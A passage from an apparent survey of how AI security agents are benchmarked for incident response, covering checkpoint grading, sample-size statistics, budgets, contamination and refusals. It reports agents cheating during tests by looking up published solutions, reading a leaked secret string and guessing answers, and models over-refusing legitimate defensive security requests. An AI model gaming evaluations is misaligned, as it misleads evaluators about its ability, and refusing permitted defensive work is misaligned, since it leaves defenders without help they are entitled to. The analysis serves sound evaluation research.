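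Mistakes also do more harm in an incident than a bad patch does in a test environment, because disconnecting the wrong server can interrupt a business or destroy evidence. CyberGym-E2E gives credit for any real vulnerability, but a company under attack needs to find the intrusion it actually has. On the other hand, responders usually start from an alert, while agents in the full task start with no lead. That could make the gap between component and end-to-end results smaller in incident response.

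### What a pass or a fail hides

An all-or-nothing result gives a developer little idea of what to fix. *AgentEval* (2026) describes how this can waste effort and presents a tool that grades each step of an agent's work. In a trial with three engineering teams, the tool traced 23% of one agent's failures to a single bug that cut off part of the text the agent retrieved. Fixing the bug reduced the failure rate by 8 percentage points. An engineer on one team said the tool had revealed three chains of errors that end-to-end testing had missed.

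A pass can also be misleading. In the matches that Balassone and colleagues ran, a defence could count as complete just because the attacking agent never found a way in. Shi and colleagues found that a few patches graded as successful only added a check where the program crashed and did not fix the underlying flaw. *PatchBench* (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks. The success rate was 1.83 times as high when a patch only had to stop the original crash as when it had to pass the full set of checks.

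Stricter tests can lower the score much further. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an attacking agent could respond to each of the defender's code changes, and the defender won only 2 of 117 rounds. This result suggests that stopping the original attack once is weak evidence that a repair will last. It isn't a general success rate for patches, because the agents carried on from one round to the next, so the rounds were not independent.

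End-to-end tests also tend to be small, because each incident takes a lot of work to build. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the true success rate by chance. For n independent incidents and a true success rate of p:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) = 0.158

With ten incidents and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. An agent that solves half of all incidents would score 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, about a third of the time. For the difference between two such agents, each tested on its own ten incidents, the standard error is about 22 points. Reducing the standard error for a single agent to 5 points takes 100 incidents. Running the agent several times on the same ten incidents reduces the effect of its own randomness, but can't show how the agent would do on other incidents.

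CyberGym-E2E has enough tasks to avoid most of this problem. At a success rate of 20% on 615 tasks, the standard error is 1.6 points. Even so, the 1.5-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex on the full task could easily be due to chance.

### Elastic's test suite: choosing the skill and the tool

Some evaluations examine the decisions an agent makes to reach its answer. Elastic plants records of one invented intrusion in a working copy of its security software and sends every model the same 21 requests, three for each of seven capabilities, ranging from clear to ambiguous. Every model runs in the same agent with the same tools, and the judge doesn't know which model produced which answer.

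Elastic distinguishes between choosing a skill and choosing a tool. A skill is a built-in feature for a type of work, such as alert analysis, and choosing it gives the model access to more tools. Four of the seven capabilities Elastic tests involve these built-in skills, and two involve custom tools, including one that looks up a file on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and one that opens a case. The seventh is writing automated workflows, which the test software runs to check whether they work. Elastic found that the ranking of models changed from one capability to another.

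The judge grades each capability from 1 to 10, based on the quality of the answer and the choice of skills and tools. An agent that skips a necessary tool can get no more than 6, even if its answer is right. This penalises an agent for calling a file malicious without looking it up, a mistake that a grader who saw only the final answer would miss. But because the grade combines the answer, skills and tools, someone has to read the record of the agent's steps to find out which of the three lowered it.

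Elastic excludes attempts that crash or time out from the quality grade and reports them separately. A buyer needs both figures, because a model can get a high quality grade and still crash or time out often.

The suite comes closest to end-to-end grading in its multi-step requests, where the agent actually opens cases and creates chat channels. But the agent's instructions already tell it to confirm the threat before responding, and one of the requests lists the steps in order. These tests are therefore a better measure of whether a model can carry out a plan than of whether it can make one.

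The answer key can also mark a correct answer wrong. The file that stands in for malware is EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus products flag so that people can test them. It gives the same VirusTotal result every time, but a model that recognised it and called it harmless would be marked wrong.

### Grading the outcome of a response

Another approach is to measure what happened to the organisation's systems. Gao, Hammar and Li's *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* defines recovery by six conditions: the defender has contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the system and restored the service. Recovery time is the total time the defender's actions take until all six are true.

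Their test counts penalty units rather than minutes. Each action counts as one unit, or two if GPT-5.2 judges it unnecessary, and a failed recovery counts as 20 in total. Their agent averaged 10.3 units, while three general-purpose models from 2025 averaged between 16.2 and 17.3. The score depends on GPT-5.2's judgments and on the choice of 20 as the penalty for failure. It also leaves out the agent's planning time, which averaged 20 minutes per incident.

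Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) run their agent's commands on a replica of a network with five servers in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*. They also tested the skills of the agent's model separately, and 85.3% of the response actions it proposed were as effective as the reference actions. If recovering a server took six such actions and the agent had only one try at each, it would succeed about 39% of the time. Yet the complete agent recovered from around 90% of incidents, probably in large part because it tries each action in the replica and proposes another if the first one doesn't work. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different incidents, but it shows that error correction can make an agent much more successful than its component scores would lead one to expect.

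A higher score on one skill can also accompany a worse outcome. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) tested a similar agent on a network with 33 components. In the simplest of three attacks, the agent's F1 score for identifying the attacker's actions was 61.0%, and it recovered the network in 90% of trials. In the most complex attack, its F1 score was 94.1%, but it recovered the network in 86% of trials. Complex attacks are harder to undo, so understanding an attack better doesn't guarantee a better recovery.

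The same experiment shows why the definition of recovery time matters. In the simplest attack, the agent's commands ran in 44 seconds and GPT-5.5's in 67. But the agent spent about 80 minutes planning and checking, while GPT-5.5 spent less than 29. A company whose servers were offline would have waited far longer for the agent, although the agent was more likely to succeed (90% against 72%).

Outcome measures can also track the attacker's progress. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests defending agents against live attacking agents, and its scores include how many machines the attacker takes over and how long that takes. On one simulated company network, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. A smaller model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6.

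Such measures are still uncommon. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* cites 25 papers that report some measure of time, but only seven that report service availability or a similar score for defensive performance. The scarcity is understandable, because researchers need a network they can attack, repair and reset for every trial. They also have to decide how many minutes of lost service to accept in return for a lower risk that the attacker returns.

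### When to use each kind of grading

*SoK* (2025), a survey of security agents, recommends checking each stage separately and also scoring the whole process. Few teams have the resources to do both thoroughly, so it helps to first consider how an organisation plans to use the agent.

Component scores are a good guide if a human analyst will check the agent's work after every stage, because the analyst will correct the inputs to the next stage, much as a component test supplies correct ones. They also suit a company that wants help with one job, such as sorting alerts. Developers need them to find weaknesses, especially when an agent fails nearly every full task and its end-to-end score would stay close to zero whatever they changed. Component tests also cost less to repeat on hundreds of cases, which makes small improvements easier to detect.

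An organisation that wants an agent to disconnect servers or disable accounts without approval needs end-to-end results, including the effect on services that the attacker never touched. Component scores cannot replace end-to-end results, because the agent will have to act on its own earlier findings. End-to-end tests are also better for comparing whole products, which may include checks and retries that make up for a weaker model.

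Many organisations will want something in between, where the agent investigates alone and a person approves the response. The fairest test would let the agent's errors carry forward through the investigation and grade the findings it presents for approval. It would test the agent's response separately, starting from findings that a person has corrected. This still wouldn't measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes, and a reviewer may approve a confidently worded but incomplete report. In the invented case, the reviewer could easily approve a well-written account of the miner that never mentions the private key.

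## Can checkpoints show both the overall result and where an agent failed?

Checkpoints are a compromise between end-to-end and component-level grading. The agent does the whole task, but the benchmark scores individual findings or actions along the way. ExCyTIn-Bench, IR-Bench and SecRespond all use checkpoints, but they differ in how they choose them and how they treat unfinished work.

### ExCyTIn-Bench: rewards along a chain of evidence

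In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on the cloud systems of a fictional company and collected the logs in a database of 57 tables. For each attack, they built a graph linking every alert to the accounts, machines, addresses and other entities it mentions. A language model wrote questions from the graph. Each question gives the agent one alert and two of its entities as a starting point, and asks for an entity attached to a different alert. The shortest path from the starting point to that entity is the reference solution, and its steps are the checkpoints. The method produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test set.

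The agent searches the database and submits an answer. A right answer earns 1. A wrong one can still earn something:

partial reward = sum of 0.4^k over the earlier steps that the submitted answer contains

Here k counts back from the final answer, so the step just before it is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on. In the invented SSH case, a question might start from the alert about the miner and ask which other server the attacker entered. The reference solution goes from the miner to the "deploy" account, then to the foreign address that logged in to it, and finally to the database server. An agent that wrongly names the mail server but mentions both the account and the address scores 0.16 + 0.4 = 0.56. If it mentions only the account, it scores 0.16. Partial rewards add up to less than 0.67 however long the chain is, so a wrong answer always scores well below a right one.

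The method wouldn't produce this question, though, because both ends of the chain have to be alerts and the login to the database server didn't trigger one. An answer key built from alerts can't test whether an agent finds activity that triggered no alert.

The partial reward also depends on what the agent writes in its answer, not on what its searches found. An agent that found the account and the address but submitted only "the mail server" would score 0, the same as one that found nothing. The reward therefore reflects only the steps that the agent reports, although Microsoft (2025) promotes the benchmark, which its researchers helped to build, as a way to understand how a model reaches its conclusions.

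Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average reward, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Both models date from November 2025. The breakdown by attack is informative, since Opus 4.5's average ranged from 0.491 on one attack to 0.825 on another. The overall figure is harder to interpret because it isn't a success rate. Ten answers would average 0.60 if six were right and four earned zero, or if four were right, five were wrong but earned 0.4 each, and one earned zero.

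To find out why agents failed, Wu and colleagues had to look at the agents' searches. They concluded that the main difficulty was understanding the database's structure well enough to write valid queries. Across models, the share of queries that succeeded correlated with the reward at 0.86. A low reward could therefore mean weak security reasoning or weak database skills, and the checkpoints don't separate the two.

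### IR-Bench: sub-tasks within an incident

*IRCopilot* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work on 12 compromised machines from three training platforms into 130 sub-tasks, with help from three security experts. The sub-tasks cover gathering clues, analysing them, and handling and recovering from the incident. A person carried out each model's instructions without adding their own judgement. A machine counted as solved only if the model completed every sub-task on it.

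| Model | Sub-tasks completed (of 130) | Machines solved (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-o1 | 113 (86.9%) | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 (83.1%) | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 94 (72.3%) | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 (65.4%) | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 76 (58.5%) | 1 |

The models are from 2023 and 2024, so the table is useful mainly for comparing the two ways of counting. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same score if only solved machines count, but DeepSeek-V3 completed nine more sub-tasks. GPT-o1's 86.9% alone would not show that it left more than half of the machines unfinished.

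Sub-tasks also helped Lin and colleagues develop their own system, IRCopilot, which splits the work among a planner, a command generator, an analyst and a module that checks the others' output. With GPT-4o as its model, IRCopilot completed 128 sub-tasks. It completed only 55 without the planner and 62 without the analyst, both fewer than GPT-4o alone. Counting solved machines would have been too coarse for this comparison, because a weakened version might solve none.

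The whole-machine result still matters. On one hard Linux machine, the GPT-4o version completed ten sub-tasks and the GPT-o1 version completed 11. But when Lin and colleagues separately tested whether the GPT-4o version could finish that machine, it failed all five attempts. The separate test covered 35 machines and counted a machine as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. By this rule, IRCopilot solved 28 machines (80%), but only 67% of its individual attempts succeeded.

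A failed sub-task shows where a model went wrong but not why. Lin and colleagues read all 174 failures of the five original models and classified each by cause. The most common was poor strategy (74 cases), followed by wrong commands (30), overlooked information (24), misread results (14) and lost context (12). A developer would fix these problems in quite different ways, but all of them score zero on a sub-task.

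### SecRespond: a checklist for each host

SecRespond, by Wang and colleagues, has the most detailed checkpoints of the three. Security experts wrote its 280 checkpoints, with a separate checklist for each of the ten hosts (eight Linux and two Windows). The three LLM judges use each host's checklist to grade the agent's repair plan and its reports on the intrusion, the host's vulnerabilities and its configuration.

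Most checkpoints have two scores. Detection runs from 0 to 3, with one point each for reporting the problem, citing specific evidence and attributing the problem correctly. Planning runs from 0 to 2, with one point for a technically correct fix and one for completeness, which covers verification, special cases and side effects. Some checkpoints have only one of these scores. For example, reconstructing the timeline of an attack has no planning score because there is nothing to fix.

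checkpoint score = points earned ÷ points available

host score = average over the host's checkpoints

overall score = average over the hosts

Suppose an agent reports the crontab line in the invented case and cites the file, but blames a careless administrator. It passes two of the three detection checkpoints and scores 67% for detection. If it then proposes deleting the line but doesn't propose checking afterwards that the miner stays gone, it passes one of the two planning checkpoints and scores 50% for planning.

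Wang and colleagues also link the checkpoints to 52 capability items, such as handling malicious cron tasks or blocking an attacker's address. This lets them compare the same skill across hosts. The items form five groups: traces of the intrusion, mechanisms that keep the attacker's access, risky configuration, vulnerabilities, and the quality of the investigation and response.

The table gives results for six of the 23 models, and the average for all of them.

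| Model | Detection | Planning | Gap | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% | 13.3 | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | 20.2 | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 17.1 | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% | 8.5 | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 34.7 | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | 23.3 | 43.2% |
| All 23 models | 67.5% | 47.2% | 20.3 | 57.4% |

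Opus 4.7 averaged 72.4% across nine hosts, excluding a tenth that it refused to work on. No model fully solved any host, but a high average doesn't require a full solution. An agent with full marks on 22 of a host's 23 checkpoints would average 95.7% without solving that host.

On the host most like the invented case, the attacker had installed three ways of restarting the miner. Opus 4.7 earned full detection marks on 15 of the 23 checkpoints, and its plan dealt properly with all three. But it missed the leftovers of the password-guessing tool and didn't recover the evidence of the guessing itself. Its plan also earned nothing for blocking the attacker's address. It scored 77.8% for detection and 83.3% for planning, which describes its work much better than a bare fail would.

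Checkpoints are most useful when a single one separates two kinds of behaviour. Most of the attacker's actions in SecRespond raise no alert, so agents have to search for them. On one host, an alert pointed to a malicious crontab entry, and all 23 models earned full detection marks for it. On the same host, the attacker had also hidden a command in a file that runs whenever root opens a command line. This command served a similar purpose but raised no alert, and only eight models found it.

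The pattern holds across the ten hosts. Models averaged 75.4% for detecting traces of the intrusion, such as malicious files and processes, but 58.8% for detecting the mechanisms that let the attacker keep access. An average over the whole checklist would have hidden this weakness.

### What the gap between detection and planning means

Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to incomplete plans. Models often proposed the obvious step, such as killing a malicious process, but left out necessary follow-up steps, such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the business's service still worked.

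However, the gap doesn't compare two independent skills. An agent seldom plans a repair for a problem it hasn't found, so missing a problem usually lowers both scores. The grading standards also differ. A plan with a correct fix but no verification gets half marks, while a finding can get full marks for naming the problem, the evidence and the cause.

Part of the gap may also come from the instructions. Those for the Linux hosts call for a prioritised repair plan but don't mention verification or side effects, which the judges look for. Wang and colleagues later gave some models general guidance from a working incident-response team, including templates for reports and repair plans but no answers for any host. With this guidance, GPT-5.4's planning score on the host described above rose from 26% to 83%, so the model could evidently write a much better plan when told what to include.

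The guidance didn't always help. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one host and 11 on another, perhaps because the model stopped after working through the listed categories. Even so, a company that saw only GPT-5.4's original score might have rejected that model for a fault that a page of instructions could largely correct.

### Who decides what a checkpoint is worth

SecRespond counts all checkpoints on a host equally, so the experts who write the checklist implicitly weight each issue by how many checkpoints they give it. On the host with the miner, three checkpoints concern SSH settings, including a limit on failed login attempts, and one concerns the crontab entry. An agent that recommends routine SSH hardening can therefore score higher than one that finds the crontab entry, even though that entry would restart the miner.

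The length of a host's checklist also affects how much each checkpoint counts. Judging by the checklists' numbering, hosts have between 20 and 45 checkpoints, but each host counts equally in the overall score. A checkpoint on the host with the fewest therefore counts 2.25 times as much as one on the host with the most. ExCyTIn-Bench instead gives each question equal weight, so an attack with 100 questions counts about nine times as much as one with 11. If each attack counted equally, Opus 4.5's average would rise from 0.606 to 0.641 for the same answers.

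The headline figure of 72.4% also depends on weighting detection and planning equally. SecRespond's own instructions to its judges say that the two scores are "never merged into a single total". The case for keeping them separate is strong, because a model can rank very differently on each: Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth for detection and second for planning. The planning score should matter much more to a team that wants to automate repairs than to one that wants help with investigations but writes its own repair plans.

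None of these weights is wrong in itself, but benchmark builders could make them easier to judge by explaining their choice and showing whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

### Other routes and false findings

A good investigator may take a route that the benchmark's designers didn't expect. ExCyTIn-Bench gives full credit for a right answer however the agent reached it. In one example, the reference solution went directly from a user's ID to the account's security identifier. GPT-4o searched two sets of email records on the way and still found the right identifier. But an agent that takes a valid alternative route and fails at the end gets partial credit only for steps that are also in the reference solution.

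Such routes may be common. Average rewards fell from 0.347 for the shortest chains to 0.237 for chains of length five, then rose to 0.328 for chains of length seven. Wu and colleagues suspect that the longest chains have shortcuts missing from their graph, though only 31 questions had chains that long. If they are right, the checkpoints on those chains mark steps that a competent agent could skip.

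SecRespond's checkpoints mostly concern what the agent found, so the order of its searches doesn't matter. Repairs are harder to grade fairly. A plan to rebuild the server from a clean copy would remove the miner and its restart mechanisms together, but the plan's score on the separate removal steps would depend on how the judges read each criterion. For IR-Bench, the experts tried the tasks themselves, and Lin and colleagues then adjusted the sub-tasks to allow for different responses. This seems a sensible precaution for any checklist, although it covers only the alternatives the experts think of.

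A larger weakness is that a checklist of true findings has no natural way to count false ones. ExCyTIn-Bench's judge accepts an answer that names two addresses if one of them is right. Wu and colleagues consulted security experts, who thought that narrowing the search to two addresses would still help an analyst. That is reasonable if a person checks both, but an agent that automatically blocked both might cut off a customer.

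SecRespond is stricter. Inventing a file or vulnerability reduces the detection score to zero, and giving dangerous advice without a warning reduces the planning score to zero. But the judges record these penalties against individual checkpoints, so a false report that matches no checkpoint, such as calling a harmless backup script malware, seems to carry no penalty. An agent could therefore raise its score by reporting everything that looks slightly odd.

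*SIR-Bench* deals with this by measuring false alarms separately. The tested agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents but dismissed only 73.4% of false alarms. A benchmark with checkpoints could add a similar measure by planting harmless but suspicious-looking items on each host and counting how many the agent reports as malicious.

### Does a good written plan mean that the repair works?

Nobody runs the repair plans that agents write for SecRespond, although the instructions for the Windows hosts tell the agents that another agent will run them. A plan can look correct and still fail because a command has the wrong path or the steps are in an order that lets the miner restart. It can also remove the attacker's tools but break something else, as happened in the matches between attacking and defending agents described earlier.

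Sleeba and Nath warn that clean-up can also destroy evidence. SecRespond's instructions recommend backing up or isolating suspicious files instead of deleting them, but a written recommendation doesn't show that the copy would be usable.

IR-Bench provides somewhat better evidence, because a person ran the models' commands on real machines, where a wrong command could fail visibly. The best test would restore a copy of the compromised host, run the plan, restart the machine, and check whether the attacker's access is gone and the legitimate services still work. This would take more work, but it is only necessary for the planning score. Judges could still grade the reports for detection.

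The three models that graded the reports, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also among the 23 models tested. Each therefore supplied a third of its own score, which could have introduced bias. Wang and colleagues found that the judges differed mainly in strictness and that none gave noticeably higher scores to its own model family. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second to last on the average of the two scores, despite being a judge.

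A human expert also graded ten reports on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert and the judges were within one point on 98% of the checkpoints, and their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.94. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert. The close agreement is good evidence that the judges applied the checklist as intended, although one expert using the same checklist can't show that it rewards the right things.

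### Why 280 checkpoints are not 280 trials

SecRespond's 280 checkpoints come from only ten hosts, and results on the same host tend to rise and fall together, so they are less able to detect small differences between models than 280 independent checkpoints would be. On one Windows host, nearly every model missed that the attacker got in through guessed passwords and a service with weak permissions. These models lost detection points on several checkpoints, and most also lost planning points because they didn't propose fixing weaknesses they hadn't seen.

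Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which estimates how much the clustering of results reduces the information in a sample. It depends on the number of checkpoints per host, m, and on the within-host correlation, ρ. The correlation is 0 if results on the same host are unrelated, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Wang and colleagues don't report this correlation, so the following calculation assumes a value of 0.2 and gives every host the average of 28 checkpoints:

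design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 27 × 0.2 = 6.4

effective sample = 280 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 44

Under this assumption, the 280 checkpoints contain about as much information as 44 independent ones. If each checkpoint were pass or fail and the true success rate were 70%, the standard error would be 6.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 280 independent checkpoints. The effective sample size depends heavily on the correlation. It is about 76 at a correlation of 0.1 and about 19 at 0.5.

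The same calculation puts the sizes of the three benchmarks in perspective.

| Benchmark | Attacks, machines or hosts | Questions, sub-tasks or checkpoints | Effective sample if ρ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | 8 | 589 | 38 |
| IR-Bench | 12 | 130 | 44 |
| SecRespond | 10 | 280 | 44 |

The true correlation probably differs between the two benchmarks. It may be lower for ExCyTIn-Bench because the agent starts each question afresh, while all of SecRespond's checkpoints for a host depend on one investigation. But the table shows why 589 questions about eight attacks may provide no more information than 130 sub-tasks on 12 machines.

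SecRespond's published scores show the problem without any assumed correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GLM-5.1 on detection by 78.2% to 76.3%, yet GLM-5.1 scored higher on six of the ten hosts. Opus 4.6 was almost 36 points ahead on the Windows host with the weak service permissions, and without that host GLM-5.1 would lead by 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference, estimated from how much the gap varies between hosts, is about 4.8 points, so we can't tell from this benchmark which model is better at detection.

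Longer checklists would help little. With the same assumed correlation of 0.2, doubling the checkpoints on the same ten hosts would raise the effective sample size only from 44 to 47. Adding ten more hosts with 28 checkpoints each would raise it to 88.

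## How much of a score comes from tools, budgets, refusals and leaked answers?

A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on the agent's budget and tools, whether the model refuses the task, and whether it has already been exposed to the answers. *Beyond Success Rate*, which Kassianik, Nelson and Singer published in July 2026, has evidence on most of these factors. They ran models in one harness on two benchmarks and recorded what the attempts cost. The offensive benchmark is Cybench, a set of CTF challenges. The defensive one is the first version of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a log-search competition, with 31 questions about two attacks.

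Each model tried every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the BOTS points, the highest share, with 603 tool calls across all its attempts. DeepSeek v4 Flash earned 73.0% with 4,450 calls.

### What a bigger budget buys

To estimate the effect of a smaller budget, Kassianik and colleagues went back over the records of finished attempts. They added up the cost of each attempt and counted it as a failure if the total passed $0.80:

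score at $0.80 = points from attempts that cost $0.80 or less ÷ points available

On Cybench, a solved challenge counts as one point.

| Model | Cybench at $0.80 | Cybench at $2.10 | BOTS at $0.80 | BOTS at $2.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra money does more for attack than for defence. On Cybench, which tests attack, it pays for more commands and more chances to recover from a false start, while on BOTS, which tests defence, it often pays for more searches after the agent has already overlooked the relevant field. Three models are too few to settle the question. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash fit this explanation, but GPT-5.5 gained more on BOTS than on Cybench, where it had little room left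 to improve.

The spending limit didn't change the order of the three models on either test, but it changed the gaps between their scores. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek v4 Flash on BOTS by 1.1 points at $0.80 and by 8 points at $2.10.

Kassianik and colleagues also reran DeepSeek v4 Flash on BOTS with the spending limit doubled to $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −4.9 to +6.9 points). But the agent didn't use the extra money, and the second run cost less in total than the first ($39.29 compared with $43.50). More of its attempts hit a separate 250-message limit, 14 out of 93 compared with 8 in the first run. The result shows that the spending limit wasn't what held this agent back, but more work might still have helped.

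### What a model can answer without the logs

Splunk released the BOTS data in 2017, so models may have seen the questions and answers in training. To check, Kassianik and colleagues asked the same questions without any tools, including log search and the web. They tested one version with only the question and another that added the official answers to any earlier questions it depended on.

| Model | Question only | Question and earlier answers | Full agent |
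| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

The questions are about one particular set of logs, so a model that hasn't seen them before should rarely answer correctly without tools. Some answers may be guessable from the wording or from general knowledge of the malware. But every model was given the same wording, and Sol scored 50.5% without tools while Terra scored 18.4%, although the two did about equally well with tools. Memorization seems the most likely reason. Kassianik and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with contamination and doesn't show how it happened.

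The table undermines close comparisons. Opus 4.8 beat Terra by 1.8 points, but up to half of Opus's points could have come from memory, so these scores don't show which model would do better on a new incident. Subtracting the first column from the last doesn't isolate skill either, because a model that remembers an answer might have found it in the logs anyway.

Answers can also leak while the test is running. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its own test records in 2025 and found agents looking up published solutions to Cybench challenges. GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and o3 once. In another case, agents found a secret string accidentally left in a configuration file. Successful cheating was fairly rare, but attempts were common. Every model tried to guess at least one Cybench string, and none of the guesses worked.

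CAISI distinguishes this from training-data contamination because it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. The BOTS agents could search the web, and the test without tools can't detect answers found that way because it removes web search too.

Fresh test material keeps agents from remembering or looking up the answers, at least for a while. *LEGION* has 74 attack templates and picks new victims, attacker addresses and times for every run, so there is no fixed list of answers. The templates are public, however, and future models could learn the outlines of the attacks.

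### Earlier answers in the prompt

The prompts for the full BOTS agents also include relevant facts from earlier in the investigation for the 23 of 31 questions that depend on them. Those 23 questions carry 8,800 of the 10,300 points, or 85%.

In the invented SSH case, a question about which other server the attacker entered would include the attacker's address, even if the agent had failed to find it. An agent that makes an early mistake therefore loses only the points for that question, which makes BOTS, as run here, closer to component-level grading than its single story suggests. Kassianik and colleagues describe the task as follow-up work on a case whose main facts are known, which seems right.

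Even with this help, GPT-5.5 earned 79.5% of the points on the dependent questions and 89.7% on the others. Opus 4.8 earned 93.4% and 96.3%. Both may have scored lower on the dependent questions because those questions are harder. The figures also don't measure how the agents would score if they had to rely on their own earlier answers.

The added facts can also give answers away. They raised Sol's score from 50.5% to 77.2% when it had no tools, perhaps by narrowing down the possible answers or helping it recall the rest of a list it had seen before.

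### Refusals can reorder a ranking

AI developers train their models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and security tests contain many such requests. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117. Kassianik and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, so Sol scored 9.4%, or 11 successes in 117 attempts. It must therefore have succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse, and its score would be 100% if refusals were excluded.

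Sol scored 87.2% on Cybench in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the account for security work. That score is a better indication of Sol's ability than the two earlier numbers. The first mostly measures OpenAI's policy, and the second rests on 11 attempts that may not be typical.

Over the same two weeks, Sol's BOTS score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and Terra's and Luna's fell by 14.2 and 12.5 points. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the drops to the verification, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the runs. Sol's drop was about as large as the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so a model's name isn't enough to identify what somebody tested.

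Refusals hardly affected the BOTS scores. Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its 93 attempts but lost no points for it. Refusals matter more in SecRespond, where Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time to investigate a host infected by a self-spreading malicious software package. Wang and colleagues left that host out of Opus 4.7's average but kept it in the averages of the other 22 models. The table compares this method with two alternatives, both calculated here from the published scores for each host.

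| Treatment of the refused host | Opus 4.7's detection score | Rank among 23 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out for Opus 4.7 only (as published) | 79.0% | 1st |
| Left out for every model | 79.0% | 1st |
| Counted as zero for Opus 4.7 | 71.1% | 8th |

Counting the host as zero would also cut the headline average of detection and planning from 72.4% to 65.1%, and move Opus 4.7 from first place to seventh. If the host is left out for every model, Opus 4.7 stays narrowly ahead, with Opus 4.6 at 77.9%. The published method is the hardest to defend, because it compares an average over nine hosts with averages over ten. The missing host was also harder than most, as the other models averaged 58.1% on it for detection, compared with 67.5% across the whole benchmark.

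The choice between the other two depends on the purpose. A company with an infected server gets nothing from a refusal, so zero is the fair score. A researcher who wants to know how well a model can investigate should compare models on the nine hosts that they all worked on.

Benchmarks probably miss many refusals, because they contain only the requests their designers thought of. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from student teams defending live systems in a competition. Three models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 18.9% for incident response and 43.8% for securing a system's settings, but zero for log analysis, which may help explain why refusals were so rare on BOTS. The models date from 2024, so these percentages are out of date.

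Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8% of requests in which a student said the work was authorised, for example by mentioning the competition. When the researchers reworded those requests to remove such statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make them. This is worth retesting on current models, because if they still distrust such claims, a benchmark could lower its scores just by telling the agent that it has permission.

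### Tools, instructions and logs

The cleanest way to measure the effect of tools is to remove some and keep the model. *LEGION* does this with GPT-5.5. The full set includes tools that do part of the analysis, such as listing risky users or flagging suspicious processes. With only database queries and a threat-intelligence lookup, one agent design surfaced 84% of the attack events, down from 91%. Its precision barely moved, at 70% compared with 69%. (Precision here covers indicators such as the attacker's addresses and domains.)

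In this test, changing the model in the same agent design affected precision much more than the ready-made analysis tools did. Precision ranged from 44% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 72% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The model's larger effect may not hold where the raw data is harder to query, as in ExCyTIn-Bench.

Part of a score can also come from the starting material. Agents in APTInvestBench begin by running fixed searches on three leads. Wang, Li and colleagues found that these searches alone returned enough evidence for 16.4% of the attacker's actions. After investigating further with the full logs, MiniMax-M3 reached 59.0% and GPT-6-Astra 80.3%. Few benchmarks publish this kind of baseline, which readers need to separate what an agent found from what it was given.

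They also ran MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. It found more evidence with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, than with a basic loop of reasoning and searching. But with the basic loop, it cited a larger share of what it found, and its reports covered more of the attack. Which harness is better therefore depends on whether the score counts what the agent found or what it reported.

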